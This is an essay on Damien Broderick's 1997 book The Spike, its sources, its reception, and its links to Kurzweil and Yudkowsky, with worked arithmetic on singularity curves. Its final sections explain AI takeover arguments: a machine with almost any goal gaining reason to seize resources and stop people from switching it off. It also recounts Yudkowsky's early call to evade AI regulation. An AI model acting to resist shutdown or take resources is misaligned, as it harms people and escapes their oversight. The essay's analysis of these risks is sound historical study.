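# Damien Broderick's influence on later thinking about the singularity and AI risk

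## What The Spike argued and where its ideas came from

Damien Broderick (1944–2025) was an Australian novelist, critic and science writer. In 1997 he published *The Spike*, a book for general readers about the technological singularity, a predicted point at which machines smarter than humans cause change too fast for anyone to foresee. The title was Broderick's name for that point.

Broderick published his first professional story at twenty, earned a doctorate on the semiotics of fiction, science and science fiction, and won Australia's main science fiction awards several times. Rich Horton, in *Black Gate*'s obituary *Damien Broderick, April 22, 1944 – April 19, 2025*, thinks he coined the term "virtual reality" in his 1982 novel *The Judas Mandala*. *Broderick, Damien*, in the SF Encyclopedia, calls *The Spike* "a notable study" of the singularity but suggests that *Reading by Starlight*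 (1995), a book of literary criticism, may be his most widely influential work.

The central idea of *The Spike* is older than the book. In 1965 the British statistician I. J. Good observed that designing machines is an intellectual task. A machine better than any human at every intellectual task could therefore design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction novelist, attached the word "singularity" to the idea and brought it to a wider audience. He quotes Good's passage in *Technological Singularity* (1993). Broderick found the word "singularity" to be "kind of clunky", as he explained in the *Locus* interview *Damien Broderick* (2005), and wanted a shorter word that would make readers picture a near-vertical line on a graph of technological change.

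### Sources and editions

In 2001 Broderick said he had aimed to "pull together and popularize" ideas already in circulation. He took the idea of an intelligence explosion from Good and Vinge. The roboticist Hans Moravec was his source on robots and on uploading, the copying of a human mind into a computer. The engineer Eric Drexler was his source on molecular nanotechnology, machines that would build objects atom by atom. He also drew on the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who had written about the accelerating growth of computing power.

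Much of the rest came from the internet mailing list of the Extropians, a group within transhumanism, the movement that favours using technology to overcome human biological limits. Broderick belonged to the list, as did Dan Clemmensen, a systems expert. In *Re: The Spike, nanotech, and a future scenario* (1997), Clemmensen recalled that members had spent part of 1996 arguing about whether the change would be abrupt (a "spike") or broad and gradual (a "swell"). By his account, Broderick turned the discussion into the core of the book, made it more coherent, and added the material on Moravec and Drexler. Nearly everyone who had taken part appeared in the index. This complicates any claim about the book's influence on the Extropians, because some of its most attentive readers had supplied its ideas.

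Reed Books published the first edition in Melbourne in 1997, with the subtitle *Accelerating into the Unimaginable Future*. Americans had trouble getting hold of it. In *THE SPIKE in the USA by end of 2000* (1999), Broderick told the list that a New York publisher would take a "slightly revised/updated edition", and asked for corrections. Tor published that edition under its Forge imprint in February 2001, with a new subtitle, *How Our Lives Are Being Transformed by Rapidly Advancing Technologies*. The revisions were larger than he had announced. In a January 2001 post, *Re: The Spike*, Broderick said he had made the opening easier for a general audience, updated as many examples as he could, and added a long closing chapter, the largest change, summarising what various thinkers expected about how and when a singularity would occur. The chapter ended with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a young Extropian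 who had co-founded the Singularity Institute in 2000. A German translation followed in 2003. According to AustLit's catalogue record for *The Spike*, the German publisher gave it a title about molecular manufacturing that didn't mention a singularity.

### From S-curves to a vertical line

A single technology tends to improve along an S-curve, with slow progress at first, then a steep climb, then a levelling off as it nears some physical or economic limit. Broderick accepted this. In October 1997 a list member named Hal predicted that progress in computing would stall within ten years because of "our old friend, the S curve". Broderick replied in *Re: The Spike, nanotech, and a future scenario* (1997) with a passage from the book, which had already conceded that chipmakers would eventually be unable to keep shrinking components at a profit.

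Broderick's answer to this difficulty came from a talk Vinge gave in San Diego in February 1995, which Broderick recounts in the chapter published online as *Excerpts from The Spike* (2001). Vinge held that the trend in a whole field is usually the sum of many S-curves. As progress in one technique levels off, another is improving rapidly, so the total keeps rising. He expected computing to continue this way for another three decades.

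Broderick was rather loose about whether such a total ever goes vertical. In the opening pages of the 2001 edition, which the bookseller ValoreBooks reproduces, he describes a curve with a fixed doubling time, so that the step from one to two takes exactly as long as the step from 1000 to 2000. He then writes that the curve of progress "roars straight up" some time between 2030 and 2100. That does not follow, because a curve with a fixed doubling time is finite at every date and never becomes vertical. If capability doubles every ten years, then after *t* years it is 2^(*t*/10) times its starting level, which is about a thousand times after one century and about a million times after two.

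Suppose instead that each doubling takes half as long as the one before. The first takes 10 years, the second 5 and the third 2.5. Since 10 + 5 + 2.5 + ... adds up to 20, infinitely many doublings fit into 20 years. If capability starts at 1, it equals 20/(20 − *t*) at the end of each doubling, where *t* is the number of years elapsed. It is 2 at year 10 and 4 at year 15, and has no finite value at year 20. The twentieth doubling, which takes capability past a million, finishes about ten minutes before the 20 years are up.

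So doubling times must shrink to produce the vertical line, and S-curves that replace one another at a steady pace don't explain why they would. Good's loop does. While people design the computers, the designers' speed stays about the same, but once machines do the designing, each generation may work faster than the last and produce its successor sooner. Broderick, following Vinge, imagined a human-level machine taking charge of its own development, with its speed "doubling every eighteen months or much faster". A fixed eighteen-month doubling time would not produce the vertical line, so the argument depends largely on the words "or much faster".

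Vinge's singularity was the point where prediction fails. This requires only that change outrun human understanding, and he did not insist on a vertical asymptote. Clemmensen similarly expected the curve to become "hyper-exponential", with change so fast that it would not matter in practice that this was not a true mathematical singularity.

The transhumanist philosopher Max More was less convinced, and told the list in February 2001 that he expected "a powerful swell, rather than a sudden spike". In *That swell spike* (2001) Broderick called this a matter of perspective. The image had struck him when he sketched technological curves that ran nearly flat for thousands of years and rose steeply in the last few hundred, and on that scale a swell looks like a spike. He was right about that, but on a long enough graph any exponential seems to shoot up near the present, whenever the present is.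 Someone who drew the same picture in 1900 would have seen the line shoot up around 1900. Only the argument from self-improving machines, not the argument from scale, could show that the coming decades are special.

Broderick acknowledged that curve-fitting is weak evidence. He noted that an exponential is the next curve people try after a straight line, and he described projecting one into the future as "nothing but guesswork and faith". He also scored ideas for what he called bogosity on a scale of one to ten, giving cold fusion about 9 and the rising curve toward superhuman intelligence a provisional 5, the same as near-term nanotechnology.

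Broderick used an odd check on the computing trend, the size of the largest known prime number. The record stood at 378,632 digits in September 1996, 909,525 in January 1998 and more than two million in June 1999, although a 1997 forecast had allowed a decade to reach one million. He took this as a sign that Moore's law, the regular doubling of computing power, was holding up well. The evidence for that is weak because, as he reports, the later records came after the launch of a project that pooled volunteers' computers, so part of the jump reflects more machines working together rather than faster machines. The jump better fits Vinge's point about one method taking over from another.

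### Routes and dates

Broderick abridged the new closing chapter as "Tearing Toward the Spike", which he gave as a paper in 2000 and put online in 2001. The paper catalogues possible futures, starting with the "No Spike" outcomes, in which the singularity never arrives. It then lists seven routes by which the singularity might arrive, labelled B i to B vi and C. Route C is Yudkowsky's proposal to bring it about on purpose.

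The excerpts from the revised book explain in more detail what could determine which of these futures happens. A Spike might never happen, because exponential growth can collapse, as animal populations do when they outgrow their food supply. War could also prevent it, and Vinge made his forecast conditional on there being no general war. The physicist Roger Penrose had a different reason for doubt. He argued that consciousness depends on unknown quantum physics in living neurons, which ordinary computers can't reproduce. Vinge replied that if the process is physical, engineers can learn to reproduce it, perhaps some decades late. He then asked what people, or the machine itself, would build five months after that.

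The simplest route is faster hardware. Vinge's optimists expected human-level AI between 2005 and 2030 if a machine a hundred or a thousand times better than those of the mid-1990s could imitate a brain. If the brain processes information inside individual cells, the task might need a million times the power, and more time. Clemmensen preferred a route through the internet. In his scenario, a student working at two in the morning uses a decision-support program to improve the program itself, then the operating system, then every computer in the dormitory, and by six o'clock is running across the whole web. Broderick remarked that this looked less like a superintelligent machine than an ordinary person with a very powerful tool. The economist Robin Hanson called it "wishful thinking" because computers had been joining the network for years without any visible takeoff.

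Clemmensen also committed to a date, before 1 May 2006, and then argued that nobody should believe such dates, including his own. He reasoned that if progress is exponential or faster, most of the change needed for a singularity will happen in the final year before it. Broderick found this persuasive, though he thought the date preposterous. The argument works only under fairly strong assumptions. With a ten-year doubling time, about 7 per cent of the total change happens in the final year. More than half happens in that year only if the doubling time is less than a year, which is roughly what a sceptic would dispute.

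Broderick's own dates were later and covered a wider range. In "Tearing Toward the Spike" he expected the start to be visible within 10 or 20 years, and everything to be in question by 2030, or by 2050 at the latest. In the opening of the revised book he gave the same two years, but said the steepest part of the curve might come as late as 2100. He knew how much his view differed from official forecasts. He complained that a year-long US Air Force study of the world in 2025, released in 1996 and 3,300 pages long, didn't include a truly discontinuous technology in any of its six scenarios.

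### How reviewers received it

Australian newspapers took little notice at first. In *THE SPIKE reviewed* (1997), Broderick counted surprisingly few reviews, including two that were "venomous and patronising" and a later, more favourable one in *The Age*. Radio interviewers were more interested but did not always keep to the subject. In another *Re: The Spike*, from August 1997, he recalled that an interviewer in Perth had asked what people would be wearing in 2050 after he told her that nanotechnology would remake the whole economy within fifty years.

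The Extropians liked it more. John K. Clark, in *The Spike* (1997), called it the best popular account of nanotechnology since Drexler's *Engines of Creation*. In *Review of "The Spike"* (1997), Yudkowsky called it "A fine book. Wrong, of course", and thought no book about the future could do better. He objected that Broderick spent too long imagining life after the singularity in human terms, when people ought to be working out how to get there, and that the tone of mock horror seemed false coming from someone who had read the list for so long. Broderick replied that he had chosen the tone deliberately, to ease in readers new to the subject.

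The American edition met more scepticism. *Publishers Weekly* thought *THE SPIKE* might bring the debate to a more mainstream audience but questioned whether the average reader could manage the vocabulary. Two reviewers at science fiction magazines doubted the nanotechnology. Norman Spinrad wrote in *Asimov's* that it was probably beyond the limits set by quantum mechanics, in a passage that Clark quotes in *"The Spike" Nanotechnology and Norman Spinrad* (2001). Tom Easton wrote in *Analog* that atoms may be too "sticky" to assemble one by one, as Don Klemencic reported in *The Spike reviewed in Analog* (2001). Broderick answered, in *Re: The Spike reviewed in Analog* (2001), that bacteria and viruses already work at that scale. Their example shows that some molecular machinery is possible, but not that the general-purpose assemblers Drexler had in mind are. Broderick was more troubled that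 science fiction readers, whom he had thought of as a natural audience, were being put off.

### What would count as influence

A book that gathers other people's ideas can influence later writers in several ways, each leaving different evidence. The easiest evidence to find is a mention in a citation, acknowledgement or reading list, but a mention often shows little more than that the writer knew of the book.

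Later writers taking up Broderick's arguments would be stronger evidence of his influence, but this is much harder to establish because so many of those arguments were first made by Vinge, Good or Drexler. A later author who writes about stacked S-curves may never have read *The Spike*. Even people who had read it could credit the wrong person. In a review that Broderick partly reposted in *Norman Spinrad on THE SPIKE* (2001), Spinrad credits Vinge with coining "the Spike", which was Broderick's name. Broderick's influence is best traced through what he added himself, chiefly that name and the catalogue of routes, though the name is imperfect evidence because he said the same metaphor had apparently occurred to other people before him.

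The remaining possibility is that Broderick's influence came from publicizing the thinkers he quoted, whose ideas reached readers who would never have joined an Extropian mailing list. Yudkowsky noticed this at once and summed up the experience as "Help... I've been popularized." He was pleased to be referenced, but less pleased that his conclusions had appeared without the technical paragraphs behind them.

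## Ray Kurzweil: publication, citation and disagreement

Broderick used Ray Kurzweil's work as a source before Kurzweil became one of his readers. "Tearing Toward the Spike", a paper Broderick gave in 2000, relies on Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999). In that book Kurzweil expected machines to pass for human by about 2029, and he ended with a picture of the world in 2099. Broderick asked why the change should take another 70 years after machines could pass for human.

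If such machines could design their own successors, as Good's argument suggests, 70 years is a long time to wait for the result. Kurzweil could have answered that designing computers is harder than passing for human in conversation, or that factories take time to build no matter who designs them, but neither answer obviously explains a 70-year delay.

### Publication in 2001

Kurzweil's website, KurzweilAI.net, published Broderick's paper on 7 May 2001 and a profile of him on 18 May. On 26 July it added excerpts from *The Spike* in which Broderick recounts Vinge's San Diego talk. The book's American edition had come out that February, so these postings were useful publicity for Broderick.

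Kurzweil's site posted Broderick's work, but this is weak evidence that Kurzweil agreed with him. According to the dates in Kurzweil's later notes, the site also posted an essay by Yudkowsky on 3 May, the Unabomber's manifesto on 14 May and the philosopher Nick Bostrom's paper on human extinction on 29 May. Kurzweil was collecting what people had written about the future of technology, including work he strongly opposed.

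Kurzweil also did not need those postings to form his own account. He had already argued in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) that people misjudge the future because they expect it to resemble the past. On 24 February, J. R. Molloy copied Kurzweil's précis of a planned book, *The Singularity is Near*, to the Extropian list in *Re: Kurzweil's new Singularity/AI page* (Molloy, 2001). Kurzweil therefore had his title and subject more than two months before his site published Broderick. Broderick may still have influenced him earlier, since the first edition of *The Spike* was over three years old by then, but no source shows this.

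### The citation in 2005

The first chapter of the finished book, *The Singularity Is Near* (Kurzweil, 2005), includes a short history of the idea of the singularity. Kurzweil gives Broderick one 27-word sentence there, writing that the two editions of *The Spike* "analyzed the pervasive impact of the extreme phase of technology acceleration" expected within several decades. A note gives the publication details of both editions.

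Kurzweil gives Vinge and Moravec more attention than Broderick. He opens the same part of the chapter with a passage of about 180 words from Vinge's 1993 paper, then describes Vinge's magazine article, novel and paper in two sentences. He also gives Moravec two sentences, one of which quotes Moravec's description of future robots as "children of our minds". In the notes, Kurzweil directs readers to KurzweilAI.net for copies of Vinge's paper and an essay by the futurist John Smart. He gives no such link for Broderick's paper, although the site had hosted it for four years.

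Yudkowsky features more prominently in the book than Broderick. A quotation from him opens the second chapter, and in his notes on the dangers of new technology, Kurzweil cites Yudkowsky's work on Friendly AI (advanced AI designed so that its goals stay good for humans) and describes the Singularity Institute and its guidelines. Kurzweil drew on Yudkowsky for an argument about how to make AI safe, but in the sentence on Broderick he noted only that Broderick had written about the subject.

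The book's *Acknowledgments* suggest a closer connection. Kurzweil thanks sixteen "peer expert readers" for reviewing the scientific content and lists the subjects each one covered. Broderick's are "technology acceleration, the Singularity", and no other reader's subjects include the Singularity. Kurzweil evidently trusted Broderick's judgement on the book's central topic. He also credits the people he thanks with "many ideas and corrections", but this includes everyone he names, even his publicist and his son, and he does not say which ideas were Broderick's.

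One candidate is the timetable. In the new book Kurzweil still expected computers to pass for human by the end of the 2020s, but he put the Singularity in 2045, about 16 years later. This gap isn't exactly comparable to the 70 years Broderick asked about, because 2099 was the last date Kurzweil described in the earlier book, not his date for a singularity. He also reached 2045 by a different kind of reasoning, so the new date may not be an answer to Broderick's question.

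The research group AI Impacts reconstructs Kurzweil's calculation of the Singularity's date in *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*. Kurzweil expected a thousand dollars to buy about 10^17 calculations per second in the early 2030s. The world already spent more than 10^11 dollars a year on computing when he wrote, and he expected that to grow. If spending reached 10^12 dollars a year, it would buy 10^9 thousand-dollar machines annually, or 10^26 calculations per second. That equals his estimate for all human brains combined, at 10^16 for each of 10^10 people. He did not think this was enough to count as the Singularity. He set the date in the mid-2040s, when he expected a thousand dollars to buy 10^26 calculations per second and a year's purchases to have a billion times the capacity of all human brains.

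Kurzweil chose the threshold of a billion times human capacity, and a threshold of a million would make the date about five years earlier. More importantly for Broderick's case, Kurzweil extrapolated the date from prices and spending, without using the intelligence explosion, the idea behind Broderick's question. If the question prompted Kurzweil to re-examine his dates, he did not adopt its reasoning.

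Kurzweil also made his main forecast before *The Spike*, predicting in *The Age of Intelligent Machines* (1990) that machines would greatly exceed human intelligence in the first half of the twenty-first century. The argument from successive S-curves appears in both men's books, but Broderick got it from Vinge, and Kurzweil could have found it there too or worked it out from his own data. Kurzweil writes that he is "not sure" when he first became aware of the singularity and calls the process "a progressive awakening". He kept Vinge's word for it rather than Broderick's.

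The publicity for Kurzweil's 2005 book suggests that *The Spike* had not made the Singularity familiar to general readers. Kevin Kelly, the founder of *Wired*, praised Kurzweil for uniting the strands of thinking about the Singularity in one volume, which is close to what Broderick had said he was trying to do. Kelly also called the Singularity "a new idea, not widely known". His praise was promotional, so it is only rough evidence of how far Broderick's book had reached.

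### Whether the curve goes vertical

Broderick and Kurzweil described different singularities, although they differ less than their language suggests. Broderick wrote of a curve that roars straight up. Kurzweil says that growth will look "essentially vertical" to people without technological enhancement but that the rates "will still be finite". He explains the word "singularity" with the function *y* = 1/*x*, which grows without limit as *x* approaches zero, but says that technology will not do this, so his Singularity is not one in the mathematical sense.

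Kurzweil's arithmetic includes no date at which the rate of progress becomes infinite. He holds that the rate doubles every decade, so that in 2100 it will be 2^10, or 1,024, times what it was in 2000. He concludes that the twenty-first century will contain about 20,000 years of progress at the year-2000 rate. He seems to get that figure by counting every decade at the rate it reaches by its end (10 × (2 + 4 + ... + 1,024) = 20,460). If the rate rises smoothly, the total is nearer 15,000.

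Kurzweil adds a second level of growth. As computers become more cost-effective, people invest more in improving them, so the doubling time itself gets shorter. This would bring back Broderick's vertical line only if the doubling time shrank fast enough. Suppose that computing power doubles every year at first, and that the doubling time halves every 20 years rather than after every doubling. There would be about 29 doublings in the first 20 years and about 58 in the next 20. After 40 years, computing power would still be finite, at about 10^26 times its starting level.

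The more substantial disagreement is about what happens when machines start to design their successors. Kurzweil accepts that they will, and that each cycle of improvement will be faster than the last. But he uses this to answer critics who said that acceleration must stop once change becomes too fast for people to follow. He replies that machines will be able to follow it, so the existing trend can continue. In the view Broderick took from Vinge, self-improving machines would break the trend and send the curve upward. If Kurzweil is right, a plot of the price of computing should show no sudden jump when machines take over the design work.

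One of Kurzweil's charts fits the vertical line better than it fits his finite curve. It plots how long ago each major event happened, from the origin of life to the World Wide Web, against the time until the next one, with both axes logarithmic. The points lie close to a straight line. Complex cells appeared two billion years after the first life, about half the time from the first life to the present. The Web appeared 14 years after the personal computer, again about half the time from the personal computer to the present. If every gap is half the time remaining until the present, infinitely many events must happen before the present, and the curve should have gone vertical around 2005.

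The most likely explanation for the apparent acceleration in Kurzweil's milestones is that people remember recent inventions in more detail than ancient ones, so any list of milestones becomes more crowded toward the date when someone writes it. Kurzweil replies that the same pattern appears when he combines fifteen lists from different sources. But people living within a few decades of one another compiled all of these lists, and they would tend to share the same bias. Broderick's sketch had much the same problem, and Kurzweil's use of more data does not solve it.

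### Whether anyone can see past it

Kurzweil also thinks people can say more about life after the Singularity. He admits it is hard to look beyond the event but believes human powers of abstraction are good enough for "meaningful statements" about what follows. His main claim is that people will merge with their machines. He expects the resulting intelligence to come from human designs and carry on human civilisation, so "future machines will be human, even if they are not biological."

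This second claim supports the first, because we have much more basis for guessing what future minds will want if they grow out of ours. Broderick, by contrast, tended to treat the far side of the Spike as opaque. He still imagined a good deal of it, which was Yudkowsky's complaint about the book. He also wrote at length about uploading, one form of the merger Kurzweil had in mind. On this point he and Kurzweil differed mostly in how confident they were.

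### The exchange in *The Futurist*

In March–April 2006, the magazine *The Futurist* printed Kurzweil's article "Reinventing Humanity" with responses from five people. Two of them already had ties to Kurzweil. Broderick and the physician Terry Grossman had been expert readers of his book, and Grossman had also written another book with him.

Broderick's contribution, *Nanofactories, Gang Wars, and "Feelies"* (2006), accepts most of Kurzweil's picture. He expects affordable computers to improve a thousandfold in a decade, a millionfold in 20 years and a billionfold in 30, by which time some machines might rival the human mind. These figures imply that computing power doubles every year. If it doubled every eighteen months, the slower rate he had mentioned in *The Spike*, it would improve only about a hundredfold in a decade and a millionfold in 30 years.

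Kurzweil used the same figures. In *Kurzweil, Ray*, an undated interview on the management writer Tom Peters's website, he speaks of a factor of a thousand in ten years and a billion in 30, then shortens the 30 to 25 because of the second level of growth. Broderick doesn't say where he got his numbers, but here Kurzweil more likely influenced Broderick than the other way round. Broderick's projection also has a fixed doubling time, so its curve never becomes vertical. He had once thought Kurzweil's timetable too slow, but his 30 years put human-level machines at about 2036, some years later than Kurzweil did.

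Most of his piece is about what people might do with molecular nanotechnology. Cheap copying of the means of production could narrow the gap between rich and poor. It could also put lethal weapons within reach of "any child or psychopath", unless someone finds a way to stop portable factories from making them. Broderick then repeats a warning from *The Spike* that young men who have everything they need without working for it may find no purpose except local status, and fight one another in gangs for it. Drugs or immersive entertainment might keep them quiet, but he finds that prospect sickening too.

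The argument has some merit, because status is relative and cheap goods cannot give everybody more of it than their neighbours. But Broderick offers no evidence that comfort makes people violent, and richer societies generally have fewer murders than poorer ones. His point about weapons is stronger, since a few violent people would be enough to do great harm. He expected the "strictly unforeseeable and mysterious changes" of the Singularity to overwhelm such dangers, so it is hard to know how seriously he wanted readers to take the warning.

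Another respondent, the nanotechnology researcher J. Storrs Hall, dealt more directly with AI. In *Runaway Artificial Intelligence?* (2006), he wrote that Kurzweil "finesses the issue of runaway AI" by assuming that engineers will pattern machine minds on human brains, so that the machines inherit human morals and values. Hall agreed that this would be prudent but thought a shortcut without that safeguard was all too likely. He pointed to companies that already relied on decision software no manager understood, and thought it a short step to software that made more profitable decisions than the managers. If Hall was right, Kurzweil's merger does not settle what goals the most capable machines will have. In his response, Broderick wrote that a new intelligent species might share the planet with us, but he did not discuss what goals that species would have either.

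Kurzweil's only listed reply is to the fifth respondent, Richard Eckersley. In *Ray Kurzweil Responds to Richard Eckersley*, Kurzweil (2006) accuses him of romanticising the past and points out that life expectancy two centuries ago was in the thirties. Eckersley had challenged the value of the whole enterprise, while Broderick had mostly agreed with it, so the lack of a reply to Broderick probably means little. It does mean that Kurzweil and Broderick did not directly debate in print their differences over the shape of the curve and the opacity of the future.

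Kurzweil returned to the subject in 2024 with *The Singularity is Nearer*. In a note about him, the publisher traces the forecast of human-level AI by 2029, and the idea of merging with it, to his own books of 1999 and 2005. No source connects the 2024 book's arguments to Broderick.

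## Yudkowsky, the Singularity Institute and the question of risk

Unlike the trends that Broderick and Kurzweil extrapolated, Route C in "Tearing Toward the Spike" requires particular people to write a particular program. Broderick used this route to introduce Yudkowsky, then 20, and his proposed Singularity Institute.

The program was to be a seed AI, Yudkowsky's term for one built to understand and improve its own code. As Broderick relays the argument, programmers first produce a machine with roughly human ability and give it access to its code, so that it can take over their work. Each improvement makes it a little better at finding the next, so it might go from human level to far beyond it in a short time. The main limit on this process is software rather than hardware. If that is right, the machine can keep improving without faster chips.

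Broderick knew other versions of this idea, from Vinge and Clemmensen, but Yudkowsky was more specific about where to start. *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 1999) proposed a program "initially dumber than human" whose natural subject would be source code. Yudkowsky compared a human programmer to a blind painter, because the human brain has a part for vision but none for code. His best existing example was Eurisko, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat that had produced original results in game-playing and chip design.

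A program that can improve itself may still stop improving. Suppose each improvement leads, on average, to *k* further ones. If *k* is 0.5, the total, including the first improvement, is 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + ..., or two, and the process stops. If *k* is 0.9994, the total is about 1,667 and the process still stops, but if *k* is 1.0006 it never does. Yudkowsky used the last two figures in his 2008 paper on AI and global risk. He took 1.0006 from the first nuclear reactor, where each neutron produced that many more on average. Nobody in 2000 could measure *k* for a program that did not exist, so the speed of the take-off was a guess.

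Broderick reports Yudkowsky's forecast that such a program would arrive in 2010, with 2005 and 2020 as the outer limits, and adds that Yudkowsky may be "talking through his hat". The hedge was sensible, since no such program had arrived by 2020. But in *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky uses the same three years to discuss a deadline. He feared that nanotechnological warfare would destroy humanity, and he chose 2010 as the probable deadline for finishing an AI first. He preferred 2005, thought nobody could count on having until 2020, and said that 2010 was "not the most likely date". Yudkowsky may have offered these years as a forecast elsewhere, but if Broderick took them from this document, he misreported a deadline as a prediction.

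### Who influenced whom

Yudkowsky published his argument before Broderick finished *The Spike*. He announced the essay "Staring Into the Singularity" to the Extropian list on 18 November 1996 (Yudkowsky 1996, *Sites*). In its best-known passage, he supposes that computing speed doubles with every two years of researchers' work. Once AIs do the research, each doubling takes half as long as the last, because the researchers now think twice as fast. A growth curve becomes vertical only if doubling times shrink like this, a condition Broderick left out of the opening of his book.

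Less than two weeks after the announcement, Broderick told the list that he was about halfway through writing. He was replying to Yudkowsky's remark about the advantage of a snappy name, and suggested that "the Spike" might catch on. Yudkowsky used the term now and then in 1997, but he named his institute after the singularity.

The first edition gave about six pages to Yudkowsky's ideas. Their one clear effect on him was to make him defend himself on ethical grounds, though the subject was changing human brains, not building AI. Broderick wrote that he was horrified by Yudkowsky's suggestion of tinkering with children's brains, and Yudkowsky responded by spending a "frantic day" on an essay about the ethics of cognitive engineering. Yudkowsky also said that parts of the book were new to him, such as Moravec's description of the Exes, former humans who would seek their destinies in space.

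Yudkowsky credited Vinge, not Broderick, with introducing him to the singularity. In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, Yudkowsky (1998) recalled reading a sentence in a Vinge book he had borrowed from the library. He agreed with it, and his next thought was "I now know how I will be spending the rest of my life." He mentioned Broderick's *The Spike* only to wonder what would happen to his little brother, who was growing up with a copy. *Singularity Analysis* (Yudkowsky, 1998) refers to "Vernor Vinge's Singularity". In a later memoir, *Raised in Technophilia*, Yudkowsky named Jerry Pournelle's *A Step Farther Out*, a defence of technology that he read at nine, as one of his major childhood influences.

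The Institute's circle did much the same. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, credits Good with the idea of an intelligence explosion and cites Vinge and Kurzweil for the word "singularity". A reading list by Roko Mijic and Michael Anissimov, who worked as the Institute's media director, recommends Kurzweil, Joy and Drexler but not Broderick. *AI risk bibliography (draft)*, a 2012 list on LessWrong, the discussion site Yudkowsky founded, includes Vinge, Moravec and Kurzweil but also omits Broderick. That omission is weak evidence against his influence, because the compiler mostly wanted extended analyses of AI risk, and *The Spike* was a general survey. No debt to Broderick has been found on SL4, Yudkowsky's mailing list, either.

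Broderick gave Yudkowsky publicity, but no source shows that Yudkowsky or the Institute took an argument about AI from him. No source connects the book with any of the Institute's donors or staff either. Yudkowsky also gave Broderick some publicity. In 1997 he reported that people had asked him for half a dozen copies of *The Spike*, which he could not find on sale.

The two men were still arguing about tone in June 2001. Broderick complained to the list that a reviewer had attributed words to him that weren't his, and said that "wow" appeared in his book only in a quotation from Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky protested that he had written "gosh-wow", sarcastically, to mock unimaginative pictures of the future. Broderick agreed that the phrase was ironic, and took it to mean that enthusiasts underestimate how amazing a singularity would be. Yudkowsky disagreed, because he thought "wow" was the wrong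 reaction and that people should keep it for things that are "really cool but fundamentally harmless". About a week later, Yudkowsky published a long document on how to make an AI safe.

### Broderick's reply to Bill Joy

Bill Joy, the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, had already brought the dangers to wide public attention. In "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", published in *Wired* in April 2000, he argued that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology could make humans an endangered species, and that people should give up some lines of research. Broderick thought that Joy was right to worry but that "the risks are worth taking". He feared that opponents of technology would slow progress. Even so, he allowed that superintelligent machines might recycle the atoms in our bodies, and that careful study might justify moratoriums. He wanted a "think-ahead program" to carry out that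 study.

Whether the risks are worth taking depends on the alternative. If people must choose between having the technology now and never having it, a fairly large risk might be acceptable. If they can have it later, much smaller risks can justify waiting. Suppose that a ten-year delay would cut the chance of human extinction by one percentage point. Humanity would lose ten years of benefits but save, on average, one per cent of everything that would have followed, so the delay is worthwhile if humanity could otherwise expect more than a thousand good years. Broderick's remark about moratoriums suggests that he saw some of this, but he did not work out how it affected his answer to Joy.

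Yudkowsky was less cautious at the time. In *The Plan to Singularity* he told supporters to prepare to fight any regulation of AI, and to evade it if it passed. He added that hostile laws might force the project to move to Australia or China. He did think that humanity could die out, but he considered nanotechnology the most likely cause and wanted AI to be developed before it.

Broderick may have picked up the point about atoms from Yudkowsky. In 1998 Yudkowsky told the Extropian list that he still expected superintelligent beings to be ethical, but was no longer sure that this ruled out "taking us apart for spare atoms". Broderick belonged to the list, although no source shows he got the idea there. Yet Yudkowsky did not treat the possibility as a reason to stop. He thought humanity might die giving birth to something greater, and that this might not be so terrible. He said his dedication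 would hardly change whether the chances of the various outcomes were 0 or 90 per cent.

### How Yudkowsky changed his mind

In *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, Yudkowsky later reconstructed the reasoning behind this calm. He had argued that if life has no meaning, every outcome is worth zero, so that possibility can be ignored when deciding what to do. If life does have a meaning, humans have failed to find it in 2,500 years of philosophy, so they should build a superintelligence to find it. By this argument, anyone who objected that the machine might wipe out humanity had to say either that this would be right or that nothing was right, and neither answer gave a reason not to build it.

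The argument fails because it assumes that any mind intelligent enough to work out what humans mean by "right" would be bound by it. A machine could understand exactly what people value and have no interest in bringing it about. Yudkowsky later wrote that he had not noticed he was assuming this. He blamed a lack of rigour, because he had been ready to act on a "best guess" about things he did not understand.

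It took him time to see the mistake. He first noticed that humanity's survival was at stake during a debate about nanotechnology in 1997 or 1998, when fellow enthusiasts claimed that defence would be easy and talked of unassailable diamond walls. He pointed out that diamond does not stop a nuclear weapon. *The Spike*, which discusses nanotechnology at length, had recently come out, but he does not mention it in his account. The discovery gave him a new reason to build AI quickly.

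Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, treated benevolence as something designers have to produce. He asked whether a new mind would be helpful or hostile to people, and set out the features it would need to be helpful. This was a large step away from assuming that intelligence brings good values, but he still expected to build such a mind. According to LessWrong Wiki's *Yudkowsky's Coming of Age*, the full change in his thinking lasted from roughly 2000 to 2003. Yudkowsky (2008), in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, described the moment he realised he had to stop and say "I'm not ready."

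In the comments on that post, Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, said he thought this strategy was risky. He expected that making an AI friendly would take longer than building the first powerful AI, so a group that did the safety work first would probably lose the race. Another commenter, Vladimir Nesov, replied that there was no point in reaching a bad outcome sooner. They could both be right, in which case careful developers would lose to careless ones and only a rule that binds everyone would help.

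Yudkowsky eventually reached that conclusion himself. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Nate Soares, the president of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, call for a worldwide halt to the development of superintelligence. Their case, much of which Yudkowsky had made in the 2008 paper on global risk, explains why machines might want to use our atoms for something else. Broderick had raised that possibility without explaining it.

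The explanation starts from the point that a mind's ability to achieve goals does not determine which goals it has. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more matter and energy, and harder to achieve if somebody switches the machine off. Even without hating anyone, a machine whose only goal was to prove theorems would therefore have reason to take resources that people need and to stop them from interfering. People would be safe only if its goals gave enough weight to their survival, and most possible goals give it none.

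Builders who try to choose better goals may still choose bad ones. Somebody might program a machine to bring about a favourite political system and find that it made people miserable. Builders may also have a good goal in mind but end up with a machine that pursues something else. In response to a proposal to train machines to value smiling human faces, Yudkowsky wrote that a powerful enough machine might satisfy that goal by filling space with microscopic smiley faces.

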